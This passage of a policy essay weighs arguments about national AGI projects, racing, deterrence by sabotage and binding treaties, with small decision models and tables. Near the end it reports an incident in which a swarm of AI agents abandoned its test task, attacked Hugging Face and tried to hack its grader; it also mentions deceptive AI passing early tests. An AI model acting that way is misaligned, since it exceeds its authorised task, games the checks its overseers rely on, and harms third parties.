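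He calls his main claim descriptive, since he expects the government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 whether or not that is a good idea. Someone can share this forecast without wanting the takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a similar scenario, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features. Someone who opposed the project could still want those features ready in case it happened.

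The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports deeper government involvement but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner also has doubts about whether a government could run one well. He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because their alignment tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident they would decide competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

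Critics object that such a project could start the race it is meant to win. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults him for not taking a pause seriously enough, and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic that AGI wouldn't lead to nuclear war. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, disputes his dates for AGI and warns that persuading security officials of "false existential stakes" is itself dangerous.

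The two-state game covered earlier shows how the danger could arise. In its high-risk version, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. A Chinese official might put the chance of American restraint at 40 percent, then lower it to 20 percent after Washington announced a project to gain a decisive lead. The official should then favour racing, even though their estimate of AI's danger hadn't changed.

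Aschenbrenner expects China to notice anyway, as AI companies' revenues soar and their data centres grow. On that view, a national project would provoke little that wouldn't have happened without it. But a commercial boom and a secret effort to gain military dominance would probably alarm Beijing to different degrees. He also doesn't seem to consider that the security protecting the American lead would make it harder for China to check whether the United States was slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause, such secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

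The offer to China has a problem with timing. If the United States makes it early, China may reject it because it still hopes to win. If the United States waits until victory is certain, nothing will force it to keep its promise of non-interference, and China will know that. Aschenbrenner expects a defeated rival to negotiate because it has no better option. *The Manhattan Trap*, discussed earlier, suggests that attacking the data centres before the project is finished could be a better option. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that everyone would have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters.

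Another objection is that a single project could produce a domestic tyranny. Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, because the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He notes that the American armed forces could seize power today, but centuries-old courts, laws and habits prevent it, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. As a new check, he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project. He also wants close allies such as Britain and Japan to take part, partly as a check on the United States.

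Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship weakens this reply. In his chapter on China, he argues that superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent because robot soldiers and police would obey one leader perfectly, ending the risk of coups and popular revolts. An American president with the same machines would have no generals who might refuse an order. The old institutions would protect people only if someone had built equivalents into the new ones, such as AI systems that reject illegal commands or need approval from several branches of government. That may be possible, but he concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. Someone who agreed with him about China could therefore still oppose a single project until that work was done.

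### If the rival would build it anyway

The argument from rival domination doesn't depend on a national project or an intelligence explosion. A participant in an online debate about slowing AI said many people in the industry believe that AI is less likely to turn against humanity than China is to establish a lasting dictatorship if democracies give up AI unilaterally. The participant added that AI safety had at the time attracted less interest in China than in liberal democracies, so leaving the technology to China might also raise the risk of an accident.

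A simple model shows what the argument needs. Suppose a country can either build superintelligence, in which case it is sure to finish first, or stop alone. Whoever builds it loses control with probability $m$. If the country stops, its rival builds superintelligence with probability $w$, and a rival that keeps control always dominates everyone else. As in the earlier treaty example, a misaligned takeover has a badness of 1 and domination a badness of $d$. The expected loss is $m$ from going ahead and $w\,[m+(1-m)\,d]$ from stopping, so going ahead is better when

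$$d > \frac{m\,(1-w)}{w\,(1-m)}$$

The table shows how bad domination must be, compared with a takeover, before going ahead is the better choice.

| Chance that the builder loses control ($m$) | Rival builds with 30% probability | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 90% | 21.00 | 9.00 | 2.25 | 0 |

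The size of the risk makes no difference in the last column, as in the two-state game when a second racer adds no danger. In the other columns, greater fear of AI favours stopping. At a 90 percent risk and an 80 percent chance that the rival goes ahead, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as a takeover to justify building. The participant who set out the argument similarly concluded that credible evidence of a large risk could change these decisions, because people's estimates of AI risk come up in them repeatedly.

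If the rival is also more careless, a person could favour going ahead even if they did not mind domination at all. Suppose the country would have a 20 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and its rival would have a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that the rival has an 80 percent chance of building one if the country stops. Stopping then carries a 24 percent chance of an AI takeover, compared with 20 percent for going ahead. If the rival had only a 50 percent chance of building one, the risk from stopping would fall to 15 percent.

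This argument is only about stopping *alone*. MIRI's draft treaty would bind China as well, so the argument counts against the treaty only if we add another claim, such as Aschenbrenner's claim that China would cheat. The model also leaves out the effects of a real race, in which both sides cut corners and going ahead raises $m$ for everyone.

People disagree about $d$ too, and for reasons that have little to do with AI. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese leadership would do with superintelligence. He objects to dictatorship not only because he thinks Western values are better, but also because he thinks nobody knows which values are right, so societies need to be able to notice and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship couldn't do. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a milder outcome in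 which rulers who knew that no one could overthrow them might have less reason to fear protest and could permit much freer speech. The post also cautions that secure authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech which can't change anything may be worth little.

If governments on both sides reason this way, the combined risk is higher than the risk each one accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If two states each took an independent 20 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 36 percent. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

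### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals. It could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. They expect rivals to disable the project before either happens. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

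A government might sabotage a project either because it expects the AI to escape or because it expects the AI to obey. The Summit attendees in the earlier example chose a policy based on which of these catastrophes they feared more, but here either fear is a reason to make the same threat.

Rivals could start with espionage, then secretly tamper with training data or bribe insiders, then openly attack power and cooling systems with cyberweapons. Missile strikes on data centres are among the most extreme steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

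Threats can restrain a government that doesn't fear AI, which appeals for a mutual pause can't. In the low-risk version of the two-state game, a state that races while its rival holds back expects a payoff of 4.5, compared with 0 for restraint, so it races. Suppose the rival can disable its project with probability $s$, at a cost to the racing state of 5. Racing then stops paying when

$$4.5\,(1-s) < 5s$$

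which holds for any $s$ above about 47 percent.

Fear of AI still matters for the state that makes the threat, because it has to be willing to attack. Suppose an attack always succeeds but has some chance of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. With the low-risk figures, that state loses 14.5 by doing nothing, so it should attack if the chance of war is below 14.5 percent. With the high-risk figures, the limit is 28 percent. A government that takes the danger from AI more seriously can therefore make a more credible threat.

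Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project because satellites would reveal its location, and because China wouldn't wait quietly for the United States either to lose control or to dictate terms. They also note that many of the top researchers such a project would need are Chinese nationals. They object to a moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because states would secretly break any agreement that lacked verification and the threat of force.

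That last objection applies to a voluntary moratorium, but much less to MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for verification and the use of force. The two plans also have much else in common. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track AI chips to keep them from terrorists, and they suggest inspections and joint off-switches to make the standoff safer. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Much of the disagreement is about sequence. MIRI wants states to agree first and then enforce the agreement, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual threats to give states a reason to accept inspection. They would also let states keep competing in chips, drones and other uses of AI short of superintelligence.

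*Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because both sides would slow down, but it gives three reasons for caution. Sabotage could lead to military escalation. It would also probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently. Finally, if developers learned to protect their systems against cyberattack, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

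The secrecy that makes sabotage attractive is another weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. But a government may then mistake sabotage for bad luck and fail to learn that its rival is willing to attack, or it may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their readiness to attack common knowledge and agree in advance on what each level of attack means. That would help, but each state would still have to judge which projects are dangerous enough to disable, and by their own account it takes only one alarmed rival to start an attack.

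A government could not fully adopt both Aschenbrenner's plan and that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the labs and defend the data centres against attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach understandings that they will not fortify data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. They all assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that a simple promise to stop would fail, but they disagree about what a state does when it sees that it is losing. Aschenbrenner expects it to negotiate, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to strike first.

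## Those who doubt catastrophe and still want binding rules

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both plan around superintelligence. Many people who campaign for legally binding rules on AI are concerned with other problems, such as algorithms that wrongly deny people health care or weapons that select their own targets. If these campaigners doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, then people can want strong governance without having a high p(doom). But it takes some care to establish that they do doubt it and that they want international rules.

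### Doubt and silence

Some critics say the risk is small. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction from a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", partly because a superintelligence would face many physical limits, and gives priority to preventing suffering from existing and soon-to-exist technology. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is one of the main disagreements between the research communities often called "AI ethics" and "AI alignment". They think people in AI ethics consider that likelihood negligible, at least for the foreseeable future.

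Other critics dismiss catastrophic AI risk without saying how likely they think a catastrophe is, and many advocates of binding rules don't mention it. The Red Cross, for example, argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons to protect civilians in war. A Red Cross lawyer who privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent could make the same argument.

Counting advocates of binding rules as doubters when they have given no estimate of catastrophic risk would exaggerate the evidence that doubters support such rules. Suppose that 80 out of 100 advocates have never given an estimate, and that their views resemble those of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median estimate was 5 percent. About 40 of the 80 would then put the risk at 5 percent or more, so it would be wrong to count them as doubters.

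### The critics of the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), a research institute Gebru founded.

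They call the letter's risks "hypothetical" and its powerful digital minds "imaginary". They don't give a probability, though their words suggest they think it is tiny. But they argue that these risks should get no weight in policy while companies are doing harm now. The harms they list are the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

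They want laws that make companies tell people when they are looking at synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and answer for what their systems produce. They also want a say for the people most affected, including migrants at digitally monitored borders, artists whose work companies have used, and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems. They even agree with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

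In their reply, Gebru and her co-authors also reject the assumption, made in the race models covered earlier, that competition leaves each developer little choice. They say the race towards larger systems results from decisions companies make for profit, and that regulation can change those decisions. Someone who believes this has less reason to worry that if their country forbids a system, a rival will inevitably build it.

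But the statement does not call for a treaty. A single country could pass every law it calls for, at least for the companies within its reach. The statement is good evidence that people can dismiss catastrophe and still want binding rules, but it doesn't show whether they want those rules to be international.

Bristow and colleagues add that the two communities differ in their values as well as their forecasts. In their account, alignment researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worse off. Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 1 percent could still disagree about which problem the next law should address. Mitchell made a similar point to Reuters, saying that some people don't have the privilege of ignoring harms that are happening now.

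### AI Now and the case for national rules

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization that studies the power of the technology industry, made much the same complaint about the pause letter. In its *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West says that focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks distracts from the regulation and enforcement needed immediately. Myers West and Kak give examples of harm that has already occurred in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*. Algorithms have led to people being wrongly refused health coverage or kept in custody, and the Israeli military has used AI to help select targets in Gaza.

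The institute's longest treatment of catastrophe is in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), whose first section is available separately as *The AGI Mythology*. *Artificial Power* challenges the idea that AGI is near, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it. It also describes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a narrow test that reveals little about whether AI could cure diseases. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that an AI system had solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. That makes confidence in slow progress harder to defend, though it doesn't refute the report's criticism of what the test measures.

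AI Now's main argument is that talk of AGI attracts investment, lets governments put off regulation, and encourages an arms race with China, and that warnings about extinction contribute by making the product seem all-powerful. This argument does not depend on a correct forecast, because the warnings could have these effects whether or not they are true. For the same reason, the effects are not evidence that the warnings are false.

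AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, written with two partner organizations a month before the February 2026 AI summit in Delhi, calls for "robust, enforceable regulation". It warns that voluntary summit commitments create an illusion of progress, and raises the question of whether campaigners should attend summits at all. It argues that fights are most effective at the national level and, when the issue is a data centre, in individual communities. Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, goes further in its *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, saying that government policy won't succeed either unless people build power from below.

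AI Now expects as little from multilateral promises as Aschenbrenner does, but it fears the companies that would build his superintelligence project and wants national laws to restrain them.

### A treaty on weapons that choose their own targets

The campaign against autonomous weapons is international by nature. These weapons, often called killer robots, can select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. The operator who switches one on may not know exactly whom it will hit or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI, and that a remotely piloted drone may not be autonomous.

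Several arguments for restricting autonomous weapons do not depend on superintelligence. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that this is difficult with a weapon whose effects nobody can reliably predict or limit. The UN human rights office adds that it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful death, and that criminals and armed groups could obtain such weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society organizations, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest.

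The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussion, the convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed that experts would spend two years drafting an instrument and recommending whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

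About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, all would agree 28 percent of the time ($0.99^{128}$). In practice, objections come mainly from states with advanced weapons, whose agreement matters most.

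InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider a new process outside this framework. Campaigners against landmines used such a process in the 1990s. The resulting treaty bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several countries bordering Russia have since left. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to bring in the major powers and later lose members.

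### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already concluded one binding treaty on AI, and they did so on human-rights grounds. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can join the convention, and the first signatories when it opened for signature that September included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

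The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must ensure that people can challenge decisions made with AI, that risks are assessed, and that authorities consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party may apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through other suitable measures.

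The convention binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect once five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

Amnesty International's criticism of the Delhi summit shows why human-rights groups want something stronger than a declaration. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty objected to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems. Amnesty argued that voluntary pledges and industry standards can't prevent violations or give victims a remedy, which requires a court or regulator with the power to order it.

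### Countries that want a share

For many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America, the problem is that a few countries and companies have most of the computing power and make most of the decisions. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN, wider access to the technology, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* includes their declaration in a long series of recent initiatives, along with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025 as a forum for all member states, but it can't impose rules.

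A state can ask for a say in AI governance without asking for binding limits. At the weapons talks, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand and three European states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Russia had signed the same BRICS declaration as Brazil, but InfoCom reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

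The Delhi summit was the first in its series held in the Global South. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) counts 88 signatories to the Delhi Declaration, up from 61 for the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. But DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) finds no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards and no concrete mechanisms to deal with bias, misuse of surveillance or lost jobs.

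*Reframing Impact* questions whether governments that claim to represent the Global South want binding rules. It argues that many of them offer their populations to AI companies as customers and sources of data. It also cites India's guidelines, under which regulators should avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". A government that thinks the main danger is being left behind may want more computing power and fewer restrictions.

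A country other than the United States or China might also reject an international halt, whatever it thought of the risk, because joining MIRI's draft treaty would mean accepting inspections and limits on computing under rules that those two countries control.

### Doubters who would restrict less

Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy and set out their alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They do not use the word to mean that the risk is low. Their example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth.

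Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophe mainly because organizations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This safeguard would fail if a deceptive system behaved well in every early test. They reply that deception is an engineering problem and that better AI also helps people detect it, so their argument depends on detection keeping up with deception.

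They think inequality, mass surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. In this they resemble AI Now, but they oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They argue that such limits would concentrate the market, and that if many products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as training got cheaper.

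They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and recover. Resilience against bioterrorism means screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials. For phishing, it means better email filters, since a request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, judges whether a government measure needs an unusually strong justification by whether it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, whether it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order banning the release of models would do all three, while a law punishing a company for unlawful surveillance would do none of them. The paper accepts that restricting access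 may help, but only briefly, because it puts downloadable models just months behind the best ones. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Someone who accepts the argument could therefore support much of what AI Now wants while opposing a halt, even one that worked.

The US government's position in early 2026 was more hostile to international rules. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told delegates in Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that centralized control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. He gave no probability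 of catastrophe, so his speech shows only that he didn't want policy to focus on that risk.

Kratsios wanted a national regulatory framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, with rules for each sector. The United States also endorsed the Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, although it had refused to sign the one in Paris. The Delhi text contained no enforceable standards, so endorsing it required no change of policy.

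### What makes the rules international

People who play down the risk of catastrophe evidently disagree about governance as much as people who fear it. Their arguments also draw on four other beliefs, which don't all support rules at the same level of government.

| Who | Is AI doing harm now? | Does the problem cross borders? | Is national law too weak to deal with it? | Who should have a say? |
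|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and her co-authors (DAIR Institute) | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed | Those most affected |
| AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes, through labour, minerals and data | No, if people organize | Workers and communities |
| Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots | Yes, and the danger is growing | Yes | Yes | Mainly an argument about protection |
| BRICS leaders | Less central than unequal access | Yes | Partly | All states, through the UN |
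| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Accidents are mostly local | Mostly no | People with a wide range of values |
| Kratsios | Not the focus | Governance should be local | No | Each nation |

The belief that AI is already doing harm leads to regulation, but not necessarily to a treaty. The case for a treaty depends much more on the middle two questions. Suppose AI does an amount of harm $H$ in a country, and a share $f$ of it comes from firms or governments that the country's own law can't reach. If good rules prevent a share $e$ of whatever harm they cover, and a treaty has a probability $q$ of working, the treaty can be expected to prevent an additional

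$$q\,e\,f\,H$$

With $H=100$, $e=0.5$ and $q=0.3$, the treaty prevents 1.5 units of harm in a country where $f$ is 0.1, perhaps because most of the companies supplying its AI are domestic. It prevents 13.5 units in a country that imports nearly all its AI ($f=0.9$). People in the second country have nine times as much to gain from the treaty, whatever they think of superintelligence. This fits the earlier seven-country survey, in which Brazilians, Indians and South Africans clearly preferred international rules and Americans were indifferent, though the survey had no questions about foreign companies.

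A government can sometimes regulate companies based abroad. The European Union applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there, because few of them want to lose so large a market. A small country lacks that leverage, and its regulators may be unable to get an American company to answer a letter.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim about borders. They compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, which mainly hurt the country that allowed them. Each government therefore has its own reasons to regulate, and there was never an international race to build unsafe power stations. They exclude military AI and cyberattacks from this argument, and agree that military AI is a concern. Someone could accept their argument about ordinary accidents and still support the weapons treaty.

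The chance that a treaty will hold also matters less for many of these rules than for a halt. Suppose five countries could build superintelligence, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of staying outside an agreement. On average, 90 percent of them join, so an agreement restricting biometric surveillance may achieve about 90 percent of what full membership would. With a halt, one country outside could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the chance that all five join is only 59 percent ($0.9^5$). Someone who expects every treaty to leave some countries out can therefore consistently support the surveillance agreement and oppose the halt.

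Autonomous weapons fall somewhere in between. A treaty among most states would protect many civilians, but an army that gave these weapons up might lose to one that kept them. The race models include the same fear of being the only one to hold back.

### Whether such rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe

People who expect a catastrophe can object that none of this would prevent one, and they are largely right about the two international instruments. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It would cover almost none of a government project to build superintelligence and little of a company's training run. A protocol on autonomous weapons might cover a gun that fires when a simple sensor detects a person, but not a superintelligence that runs in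 a data centre and controls no weapons.

Advocates of present-day rules reply that dealing with theoretical risks begins with the ways AI is already hurting people. Civil society groups made this argument to the US government's standards agency in an open letter described in Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024). The argument has some merit. An agency that has learned to inspect hiring software will have staff, legal powers and experience that it would otherwise have to acquire in a crisis. Laws that require companies to document how they train their models would also help a government find out who was building what. But this helps with catastrophic risk only if the agency's powers eventually extend to systems still in development, and many present-day rules apply only once a system is in use.

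A ban on some autonomous weapons could reduce one catastrophic risk more directly. Aschenbrenner worries that robot soldiers would make a dictatorship permanent because they would never refuse an order. A rule that keeps the use of force under human control would also preserve the possibility of refusal. A would-be dictator might ignore the rule, and a violation could be hard to prove because public information often doesn't show how involved people were in an attack.

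Some of the proposed rules could make a catastrophe more likely. If companies had to publish their model designs, as a strict reading of the DAIR statement would require, they might spread methods that MIRI's draft treaty would keep secret. Disclosing the designs only to a regulator would avoid most of that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar trade-off. They recommend making AI widely available, releasing models for download and having several competing regulators, but concede that these measures might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still go ahead, cautiously and ready to change course.

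The weapons talks are also a discouraging precedent for a halt. After more than a decade, states have agreed only to draft something that may not be binding, and the United States and Russia opposed going further. The comparison isn't exact, because inspectors could detect a large data centre much more easily than a change in a drone's software, and leaders who feared extinction might bargain differently from those who wanted better drones.

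The same objection applies to a six-month pause in training, which would have done nothing for somebody already in custody because of an algorithm. Brauner and Chan take extinction seriously, but argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people should talk about present harms too. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities support many of the same policies, but that people still dispute how far the two causes compete for money and attention. If the causes compete very little, someone who fears a catastrophe has no reason to oppose rules on surveillance or welfare algorithms, even if those rules leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

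## People and companies that changed their policy

Comparing different people is a weak test, because an activist and a presidential adviser differ in much more than their beliefs about AI. Following one person over time keeps most of those differences fixed. If someone's policy changes while their stated estimate of the risk stays the same, some other belief or interest has probably changed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best test case because he has repeatedly given a probability of catastrophe and revised his policy several times in 2026.

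Few such cases exist, and they involve people famous enough for reporters to record what they say. Someone whose risk estimate and policy changed together would attract less comment, so these cases can't show how often people change their policy when their risk estimate changes.

The public statements may also be strategic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that his post received more than 150 million views. If Coxon is right, a person's private estimate of the risk could rise substantially while their public estimate stayed the same.

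### Amodei's steady number

In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gave the same range in June 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he told an audience in Washington that September that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of things going "really, really well". 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview, gives 10 to 25 percent for the collapse of civilization.

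| Date | Risk | Policy | Reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10–25% | No pause (as he recalled in 2026) | Models were too weak for researchers to learn much from a delay |
| October 2024 | No number | A coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI | Autocracies might otherwise dominate |
| September 2025 | 25% | Laws requiring transparency | Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take |
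| January 2026 | "Considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 | Democracies outpace autocracies, but carefully | AI is unpredictable, and autocracies could use it for repression |
| June 2026 | 10–25% | Compulsory tests, and government power to block releases | The risks are "clearly here" |
| September 2026 | Very low on the right path, higher on the wrong ones | Slower progress, in three steps | AI is speeding up its own development, and AI agents attacked a real company |
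| November 2026 | Very small if people make the right choices | A law that limits how fast AI can improve itself | Progress is faster and the trade-offs are sharper |

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that democracies secure the AI supply chain, deny rivals advanced chips, and use their lead to gain military superiority. They would share the benefits with countries that supported them. In January 2026, Semafor reported a more cautious version of his policy, in which democracies had to move fast enough to beat autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. His risk statement that month, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), could mean that the danger was closer in time but no more probable.

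Amodei's change of policy in June 2026 is the clearest example of a policy changing while the estimate of risk stayed the same. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 he expected any detailed law to miss the most important dangers, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. By June 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that leading models could threaten cybersecurity. He now wanted outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, governments could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

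Amodei's stated reason was that the dangers had become definite enough for lawmakers to target. A person can come to believe that without thinking a catastrophe any more probable. His public estimate stayed at 10 to 25 percent, but that range is so wide that his real estimate could have more than doubled within it.

### Why he wanted to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two developments that convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had left their assigned task during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hack the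 system grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law would forbid such talks. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance.

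The essay also argues that a delay would achieve more now than it would have in 2023. Amodei writes that the pause proposed that year "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, discussed earlier, how long people should wait depends largely on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and Amodei seems to have raised his estimate of that rate.

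This can happen without any change in the overall probability. Suppose that in 2023 he put the risk at 18 percent whether or not companies slowed down. Suppose that in 2026 he put it at 31 percent if they rushed and 5 percent if they slowed down, and thought each equally likely. The average is still

$$0.5\times 31\% + 0.5\times 5\% = 18\%$$

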